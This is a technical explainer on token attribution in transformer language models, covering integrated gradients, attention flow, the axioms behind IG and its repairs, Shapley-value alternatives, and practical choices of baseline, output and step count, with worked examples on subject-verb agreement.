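# Integrated gradients and attention flow in transformers, and what attribution at one checkpoint cannot show about training

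## Attribution, transformers and checkpoints

In the study of neural networks, attribution means dividing credit for a model's output among the things that contributed to it. For a language model, these are usually tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its input. An attribution is a list of scores, one per token, each estimating how much that token contributed. Researchers also compute similar scores for a model's internal components.

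Integrated gradients (IG) and attention flow score tokens in different ways. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG, which sums the slope of the output along a straight line from a blank reference input to the real one, and tested it on networks for images, text and chemistry. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention flow, which works only on models with attention. The method treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could pass between each token and the output.

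University courses still teach both IG and attention flow; Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course material on attribution, covers both. New research also uses them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts IG to models that fill in a masked text over many steps, and *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) applies attention flow to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. Attention flow is less popular than IG, though. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that researchers seldom use it because it is slow to compute.

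### From tokens to a prediction

In a standard test case, the model has to supply the verb after "the key to the cabinets". The subject is "key", so the verb should be "is". The nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural and favours "are"; linguists call a noun in that position an attractor. Abnar and Zuidema chose this task because grammar gives a clear hypothesis about which token should matter.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study sentences of this kind in Pythia-1b, an openly released model with about a billion parameters. Each of its embeddings contains 2,048 numbers. If each word is one token, the phrase enters the model as five embeddings.

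The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 in Pythia-1b. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the vectors that enter the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The "h +" and "h′ +" are the residual connections, which make a layer add to a vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the vector at a position, at any depth, therefore equals its original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

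Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in Pythia-1b) working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. (This "key" is unrelated to the noun.) To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can draw on. A function called softmax then turns these products into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Suppose that at "cabinets" the products for the five tokens are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.08, 0.56, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.21, so more than half of the attention goes to "key". The head adds up the five value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "cabinets".

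The feed-forward block processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector (to 8,192 numbers in Pythia-1b), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back to the original size. The 8,192 intermediate values are the block's neurons.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The example uses the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A positive difference means that the model gives the singular verb a higher probability than the plural.

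Transformers differ in which positions a head can attend to. In an encoder, every position can attend to every other. A decoder has a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on all later positions to zero. The vector at "key" therefore cannot contain information about "cabinets", and only positions from "cabinets" onward can combine the two nouns. Pythia and most models that generate text are decoders. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer network without a mask. They added a special token whose final vector feeds a singular-or-plural classifier, and the network got 96 per cent of cases right.

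### Gradients, baselines and attributions

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that goes into a function. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. For f(a, b) = 3a + b² at the point a = 1, b = 2, the gradient is (3, 4). Raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and raising b by the same amount raises it by about 0.04. In the Pythia example, the inputs are 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 embedding numbers and the output is the logit gap. One backward pass computes all 10,240 slopes.

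In a linear model, each input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. But a transformer is far from linear, and a gradient describes the function only near the point where it is measured. Where the output has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for a token that did much to raise or lower the output to that level. IG sums gradients along a line to address this problem, which is called saturation.

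"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defines attribution relative to a baseline input, which the gradient does not use. Given a function F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. The baseline is needed because blaming something for an outcome implies a comparison with its absence. The suggested baseline is a black image for image inputs and all-zero embeddings for text.

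The choice of baseline changes what the scores mean. If the baseline is a blank input, the score of "key" is its share of the change in the logit gap between that input and the phrase. If the baseline is "the keys to the cabinets", the whole change is attributed to "key", because no other word differs. It is also not obvious what the blank input should be. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary left-to-right models never learn an input that stands for missing information, so a zero embedding is just an unusual input to them.

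The output needs to be specified as carefully as the baseline. When a model writes several words, each one becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran IG on a model's answers to 120 factual questions and found that the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the attribution, against 25 per cent for the question. These scores describe the prediction of one more word, given the question and the answer so far, so they don't show that the question hardly mattered. Nguyen therefore wants researchers to state, for every attribution, which score it explains, what it holds fixed and which tokens can receive credit. In the agreement example, the score is the logit gap directly after "cabinets", nothing is held fixed, and the five tokens of the phrase are the only candidates.

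### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation is a blunter way to find out whether a token matters. It means removing or replacing a part and measuring how the output changes. Abnar and Zuidema replace each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record the change in the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the model gives the singular a probability of 0.90 on the full phrase, 0.40 with "key" replaced and 0.95 with "cabinets" replaced. Then "key" scores 0.50, and "cabinets" scores −0.05 because it slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer. Experimenters can also ablate a head or a neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average over many sentences.

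An ablation score may drop only because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data, so I would be careful about calling these scores "ground truth," as the Bau Lab page does. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could separate the side effects of altering the data from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

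An attribution should be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two are easy to confuse. In the agreement example, a list of scores with "key" at the top looks right to anyone who knows English grammar, but it is unfaithful if the model produced "is" because that verb is more common.

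Researchers usually test faithfulness by ablation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) ranks tokens by attribution score, then measures the model's confidence without the top-ranked tokens and with only those tokens. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should drop a lot in the first case and a little in the second. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, and conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test, and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

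### Training and checkpoints

Everything so far takes the model's parameters as given. These are the numbers in its matrices, and one can think of the full list as a single point in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters, about a billion for Pythia-1b. Training moves that point. It starts at a random place, the initialisation. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves a little way downhill. In its simplest form, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size:

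θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The sequence of points from initialisation to the end is the training trajectory.

Training and IG both use gradients and follow a path, so the two paths are easy to confuse. IG moves the input along a line from the baseline to the real phrase with the parameters fixed, while training changes the parameters. IG's path therefore doesn't record anything that happened during training.

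A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one training step. Developers who release a model often release only the last checkpoint. The Pythia models are useful because their developers published many more, and *Pythia* (2023) explains that researchers can link each intermediate checkpoint to the exact data the model had processed by then. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints from one run of the 1.4-billion-parameter version: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. An attribution computed on just one checkpoint is a static attribution.

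### Three questions about one verb

Suppose a trained model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "is". A researcher might want to know which tokens that output depends on, what would happen if some part were changed, or how the model came to depend on those tokens.

IG and attention flow describe the output's dependence on the tokens with five scores. These scores can be useful when the model makes an error. If it had produced "are", a high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the attractor caused the error. Barez and colleagues consider such methods good for triage and debugging, but insufficient for explaining the computation between input and output.

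Finding out what a change would do requires an intervention, and the result depends on which change is made. If a model defaults to the singular when the subject is missing, blanking out "key" would leave its answer at "is", while replacing "key" with "keys" could flip it to "are". Yao and colleagues intervene inside the model, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. They replace the activity of a head or a group of neurons with either its average or its value from the other sentence. If using the average removes the preference for the correct verb, the model needed that part. If using the value from the other sentence shifts the prediction toward the other verb, the part carries the subject's number. They use a gradient-based attribution score only to pick candidate neurons, which they then test with these interventions.

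Explaining how the model came to depend on "key" requires following it through training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters at successive checkpoints, with ten random seeds for each size. At first the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. Around steps 128 to 512, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun, and accuracy on phrases such as "the key to the cabinets" fell sharply. Accuracy later rose on all types of sentence. A model can therefore get the phrase right before it has learned anything about subjects, then get it wrong because it has learned to match the verb to the nearest noun.

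Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish asking why a model gave a certain output from asking "why did the model develop this behavior?" Part of the answer to the second question may lie in particular training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate methods that score those examples from methods that score input tokens or internal components. The order of events in training is also part of the answer, and those events can continue long after the behaviour looks settled. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b had learned agreement by about step 2,000 of 143,000. Two attention heads controlled it early on, but a third had taken over by the end.

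## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to show saturation. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole rise. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0.

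IG averages the slope over every point between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the function's full increase.

### The formula and why the scores add up

With several inputs, IG moves all of them at once along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x. The score of input i is

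IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to xᵢ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance xᵢ moved. If xᵢ has the same value at both ends, its score is therefore zero.

Programs approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. For f, five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give a score of 0.8, and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't.

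The check works because IG satisfies completeness: its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). To see why, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and this equals F(x) − F(x′).

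The 2017 paper stated the theorem's conditions too loosely. It assumed that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase meets these conditions, yet the theorem fails for it. The function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas's proof of completeness requires a limit on how steep F can get and a gradient at almost every point on the line itself.

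The line from baseline to input fails the gradient condition if it runs along a kink in the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which is true along the whole line, so IG does not exist. Exact ties like this should be rare in a trained model.

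### What each axiom rules out

Completeness is one of six axioms in the 2017 paper. Each is a property that an attribution method should have for every model, input and baseline.

Sensitivity (a) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients break this axiom, as the ReLU example shows. So do deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older techniques for tracing an image classifier's output back to pixels.

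Under sensitivity (b), which economists call the dummy axiom, a feature must score zero if the function does not depend on it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some published methods assign nonzero scores to features that the model never uses. This can happen when a method estimates missing features from the known ones, because a feature that the model does not use may still help to predict one that it does.

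Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of models, aF + bG, to equal a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. In the agreement example, the score of "key" for the logit gap must therefore equal its score for "is" minus its score for "are". A method that reports the absolute value of the gradient breaks this axiom.

Completeness rules out ablating one feature at a time and treating the results as shares of the output change. Take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. The scores sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1 from baseline to input. IG gives each feature 1/2.

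Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity (a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) qualify this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Completeness implies sensitivity (a) for IG because features that match the baseline score zero, so when only one feature differs, it receives the whole change in output. A method that can attribute some of the change to features that match the baseline may satisfy completeness and still violate sensitivity (a).

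Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. Symmetry preservation requires two symmetric features to get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. This rules out attribution by changing features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time in a fixed order. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, changing x₁ first leaves the output at zero, so x₂ would get all the credit only because it was changed last.

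### Two networks, one function

The remaining axiom, implementation invariance, requires that any two networks that give the same output on every input get identical scores. IG satisfies it because the gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input. For each unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and uses this ratio in place of the derivative. The ratio covers the whole change from baseline to input, so it can be nonzero even where the function is flat at the input, and saturation is no longer a problem. But the ratios depend on how the network's arithmetic is arranged.

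Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a pair of networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. A and B therefore compute the same function. Moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1.

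In A, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's ratio is 1/2. The x₁ term raises the sum by 3 and the x₂ term lowers it by 1, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, and the ratio is 1. The x₁ term raises the sum by 2 and the x₂ term again lowers it by 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different scores for the two.

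The 2017 paper explains that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios over finite steps. That is true, although the formula printed to illustrate it cancels to an equality. The ratios multiply correctly along a single chain of units, but not where several inputs feed one unit, as they do here. DeepLIFT and IG are also closer than this example suggests. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one version of DeepLIFT converges to IG as the steps get small.

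Whether a method should satisfy implementation invariance depends on what the scores are for. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can end at different parameters for the same function, depending on the initialisation, and that this shouldn't change the scores. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input. But someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer also needs to know how such networks differ inside. IG, by design, gives the same scores to two training runs that end in the same function, however different the networks are inside.

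### Path methods and cost sharing

The straight line is only one route from the baseline to the input. Write γ(α) for any smooth route, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The corresponding path method gives input i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

Every path method satisfies completeness, by the same chain-rule argument as before. If the path doesn't depend on the model, the method also satisfies linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance.

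The choice of path can completely change the scores. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂, using a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the square between these points, the score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal path gives each variable a score of 1/2, while a path along the bottom edge and then up the side gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

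Researchers now use many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths that stay close to realistic data, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which first moves the features with the smallest gradients. Because this last path depends on the model, two models can follow different paths, and linearity may not hold. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) stresses that the path determines which parts of the model's behaviour enter the explanation. Researchers still check new methods against the 2017 axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for instance, goes through them one by one and reports that its method fails one.

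Economists had the formula first. In a cost-sharing problem, xᵢ is the amount of a service that customer i demands, F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the scores are the customers' shares of the bill. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the theory in 1974, for games with so many players that no single one makes a difference. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned it into a method for setting prices, which they applied to internal telephone bills. Their method, which is IG with a baseline of zero, increases all demands in proportion from zero to their full size and charges each customer the average marginal cost along the way for each unit.

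### Who gets the credit for a minimum?

Suppose a workshop has one left shoe and three right shoes, and can sell only pairs. The number of pairs is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the number of left shoes and x₂ the number of right shoes. For the input (1, 3), the output is 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

The IG path is (α, 3α). Left shoes are scarcer at every point after the start, so the slope is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, which gives scores of (1, 0).

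The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their real ones. In the shoe example, whichever input switches first adds nothing and the other then adds 1, so the left shoe and the right shoes get (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and Najmi call this version, in which a missing input takes its baseline value, Baseline Shapley.

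Both answers satisfy all six axioms. The argument for IG is that one more left shoe would make another pair, while one more right shoe would not. The argument for the Shapley value is that removing all the left shoes or all the right shoes leaves no pairs, as an ablation would also show.

IG scores for the minimum can change abruptly when the inputs are nearly equal. At (0.99, 1) IG gives (0.99, 0), and at (1.01, 1) it gives (0, 1). Raising x₁ slightly reduces its score to zero, even though the minimum never falls when x₁ rises. The Shapley scores barely change. This is a simple case of a result that Lundstrom and colleagues prove, that IG scores can be very sensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max functions. It also violates an axiom from economics called demand monotonicity, which says that if costs never fall as demand rises, a customer's share must not fall when that customer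 demands more. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists this axiom for Baseline Shapley but not for IG.

For IG, the same list has proportionality instead. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the size of its input. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3) is 64. IG splits this into 16 and 48, the same 1-to-3 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. The IG split is the natural one if the inputs are dollars invested in a common fund.

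Neither answer to the shoe problem is simply right. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference somewhat subjective, and Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. I also think the two methods measure different things. IG measures which input limited the output as all the inputs increased together, while the Shapley value measures how much output is lost, on average, when inputs are missing. A researcher who plans to test the scores by ablation therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

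A practical argument for IG is that it takes less computation than the Shapley value on large inputs. For a 100 × 100 image, the Shapley value averages over 10,000! orders of the pixels, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. But "the key to the cabinets" has only five tokens, so it is easy to run the model on all 32 subsets.

### The uniqueness claim of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues did not claim only that IG satisfies their axioms. They argued that the axioms single it out:

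1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.
2. Path methods are the only methods that always satisfy these four axioms.
3. An attribution method should also preserve symmetry.
4. IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

As "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges, averaging the scores from several paths can also satisfy every axiom. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over paths that change one input at a time. The paper's case for IG over the Shapley value therefore rests on IG being simpler and needing less computation. A bigger problem is that the paper's mathematical claims about path methods and symmetry are both false as stated.

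The step about path methods comes from Friedman (2004). *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. Lundstrom and colleagues compared the functions in this theorem with deep networks. A cost function is zero when nobody demands anything, never falls when a demand rises, and has no kinks. The baseline is always zero, and no customer's share can be negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises, the function often has kinks, and any baseline is allowed. Its attributions also have to be negative sometimes, because "cabinets" should be able to count against "is".

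Their counterexample uses x₁x₂ again, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The first leg adds nothing to either score. On the second, x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1, so x₁'s score is 1. On the third, x₂ falls from 1 to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂'s score is −1, even though x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input. The scores sum to zero, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms.

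Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, along which no input reverses direction. Here every such path would give (0, 0), and so would any average of them. The four axioms therefore allow methods that the theorem was supposed to exclude. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that satisfies the axioms must still be an average over paths, if non-monotone paths are allowed.

The symmetry step fails because the axiom says so little. It constrains a pair of inputs only when they have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. In all other cases, as Lerma and Lucas showed, the path can bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for inputs between 0 and 1:

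γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two inputs that move the same distance have the same exponent, so they change at the same rate. If the distances differ, the path curves. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives 0.25 to each. Both methods preserve symmetry.

In a real language model, two embedding coordinates will almost never have exactly equal values, let alone play interchangeable roles, so the symmetry axiom barely constrains the path. Lerma and Lucas still see no reason to give up straight lines without a positive argument for another path. That is a sensible reason to use the straight line by default, but it doesn't prove that the path must be straight.

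### The repairs

To restore the step about path methods, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may get a negative score if the output never falls when any input moves from its baseline value towards its real value. The detour breaks this rule because x₁x₂ never falls as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 with x₂ at 0, yet x₂ scored −1.

They prove that, for a fixed baseline and functions without kinks, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. In the proof, they use the fact that a smooth network on a bounded region has a maximum steepness, so they can add a linear function steep enough that the sum, like a cost function, never decreases. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees that the scores for this sum are not negative, so Friedman's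 theorem applies, and linearity lets them subtract the linear part again. A further theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, as long as the paths don't run along kinks.

The repaired theorem still leaves a large family of methods, including both IG and the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn narrow it down to IG in four ways:

| Distinctive requirement | Other axioms needed | IG is the only one among |
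|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation with affine scale invariance | None | Methods that use a single monotone path |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | All methods that use a baseline |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b); also non-decreasing positivity if the network has kinks | All methods that use a baseline |
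| Credit in proportion to powers | Continuity under Taylor approximation | Methods for analytic (very smooth) functions |

Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, such as when someone converts both a temperature input and the model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Together with symmetry, this forces the path to be a straight line. We can rescale every input so that its baseline value is 0 and its real value is 1. All the inputs then have equal values at both ends, and symmetry makes them stay equal along the whole path. Undoing the rescaling stretches the path but keeps it straight.

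The characterisation by proportionality comes from Sundararajan and Najmi. Their original version had the same gap as the 2017 argument. They claimed that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution to the difference between two sets of cost shares. Lundstrom and colleagues found a trivial counterexample, a one-input method that returns the change in output with the wrong sign. The axiom of non-decreasing positivity excludes this method.

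Symmetric monotonicity concerns each input's score divided by the distance that input moved. If the slope of F in one input is nowhere greater than the slope of G in another, the first input's score per unit of distance must not be greater than the second's. For example, suppose every input goes from 0 to 1. The slope of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ and the slope of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂ are both x₂², so the axiom requires the two scores to be equal. IG gives 1/3 for both, but the Shapley value gives 1/2 for x₁ in the first function and 1/3 for x₂ in the second, so it breaks the axiom.

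The rule about powers determines how the inputs to a product share credit. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a hundred times as much credit as x₂, because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. The Shapley value divides the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the IG split equitable and the equal one naive, but the equal split is not obviously worse, since setting either input to zero makes the product zero whatever the powers are. Continuity under Taylor approximation extends the rule from polynomials to other smooth functions by requiring that the polynomial approximations' scores approach the function's scores as the approximations approach the function.

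These theorems are sound, but they are convincing only if you already accept the distinctive requirement, and the rule about powers comes close to assuming the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. I find affine scale invariance the easiest to accept, since the choice of units shouldn't matter, but it singles out IG only among methods that use one path, and the Shapley value satisfies it too.

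All four results also take the baseline as given, so they are no help in choosing one.

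## Applying integrated gradients to tokens and internal activations

Anyone who runs IG on a transformer has to choose an output, a baseline and a number of steps, and the axioms don't determine any of these. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tests attribution methods on text classifiers, therefore treats IG as eight methods, one for each combination of output (probability or logit), baseline (all zeros or a mask token) and number of steps (100 or 1,000).

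A probability is usually the worst choice of output because it flattens near 0 and 1. If "is" and "are" were the only options, raising the logit gap in favor of "is" from 5 to 6 would raise its probability by only 0.004. Softmax also makes that probability depend on the logit of every other word in the vocabulary. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for explaining transformers that uses logits by default to avoid this dependence.

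Attributions for a single logit can mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input token can therefore score highly for raising the logit of "is" without making "is" any more likely. The difference between the logits of "is" and "are" is unaffected by such shared shifts.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose a toy model reads only "key" and "cabinets", gives each an embedding of two numbers, and computes the logit gap as

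F = 3k₁k₂ − c₁² + 3c₂

The embedding of "key" is k = (1, 2), and that of "cabinets" is c = (2, 1). F is 6 − 4 + 3 = 5 for these embeddings and 0 for the all-zero baseline.

IG moves both embeddings together. At a fraction α of the way along the line, k is (α, 2α) and c is (2α, α). The slopes with respect to k₁, k₂, c₁ and c₂ are 6α, 3α, −4α and 3, and their averages over the line are 3, 1.5, −2 and 3. Multiplying by the distances 1, 2, 2 and 1 gives scores of 3, 3, −4 and 3. Adding the scores within each token gives 6 for "key" and −1 for "cabinets", for a total of 5, as completeness requires.

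A program does the same with m points on the line. For token t, whose embedding is xₜ and whose baseline embedding is x′ₜ, it computes

score(t) = (xₜ − x′ₜ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₜF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

where ∇ₜF is the gradient with respect to that token's embedding and the dot product does the adding up over dimensions. The toy model shows what the approximation costs:

| Where the program measures the gradient | "key" | "cabinets" | Total |
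|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the real input | 12 | −5 | 7 |
| At 5 points, the last one at the input | 7.2 | −1.8 | 5.4 |
| At 50 points, the last one at the input | 6.12 | −1.08 | 5.04 |
| At the midpoints of 5 equal intervals | 6 | −1 | 5 |

### Steps, noise and cancellation

With five points, the total in the toy example is only 8 per cent too high, but the score of "cabinets" is 80 per cent too large. The error on "key" has the opposite sign and cancels most of this error in the total. A total that differs from F(x) − F(x′) means that there are too few points, but the individual scores can be wrong even when the total matches. Doubling the number of points and comparing the individual scores is a better check.

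The number of steps people use varies a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they explained by the system's nonlinearity. Poché and colleagues give 5 to 20 gradient computations as typical for the gradient-based methods in their library. Using so few for IG would be risky without a check.

Moving the points to the middle of each interval takes no extra computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because the error then falls with the square of the number of points, so doubling the points cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. That rate assumes that the gradient changes smoothly along the line. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the correct score between 0 and 2 is 1, but five midpoints give 0.8 or 1.2, depending on which slope the program uses at the kink.

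Noise in IG scores can be mistaken for the effect of using too few steps. If the gradient changes sharply along the line, the average depends on where the points fall, and adding points steadies it. But the exact scores can also differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Adding points then makes the estimate more precise without removing the instability. SmoothGrad, another method in the same library, averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. The resulting scores are steadier, but they describe a neighbourhood of inputs rather than the one sentence the model read.

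The last step, adding a token's scores across dimensions, can cancel large values. In the toy example, the two dimensions of "cabinets" score −4 and 3, which add up to −1. Adding absolute values instead would give "cabinets" 7 and "key" 6, reversing their order. A token with a small total but large entries may have two effects that offset each other, which the signed total doesn't show.

Even so, the signed sum is the better default. It preserves completeness, and because it is a dot product, it does not depend on the axes of the embedding space, which are mostly arbitrary. The sum of absolute values changes when those axes are rotated. The same choice comes up when combining the scores of several tokens that form one word. Poché and colleagues report scores for whole words by default, because pieces of words are hard to interpret.

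### Choosing a baseline for text

Two baselines that look equally neutral can lead to opposite attributions. In the shoe workshop, where the output is min(x₁, x₂) and the input is (1, 3), IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives all the credit to x₁, so the scores are (1, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), which means one left shoe and no right shoes, x₁ doesn't change along the path and scores zero. The output along this path is min(1, 3α), which rises from 0 to 1 in the first third of the way, and all of this rise is credited to x₂, so the scores are (0, 1).

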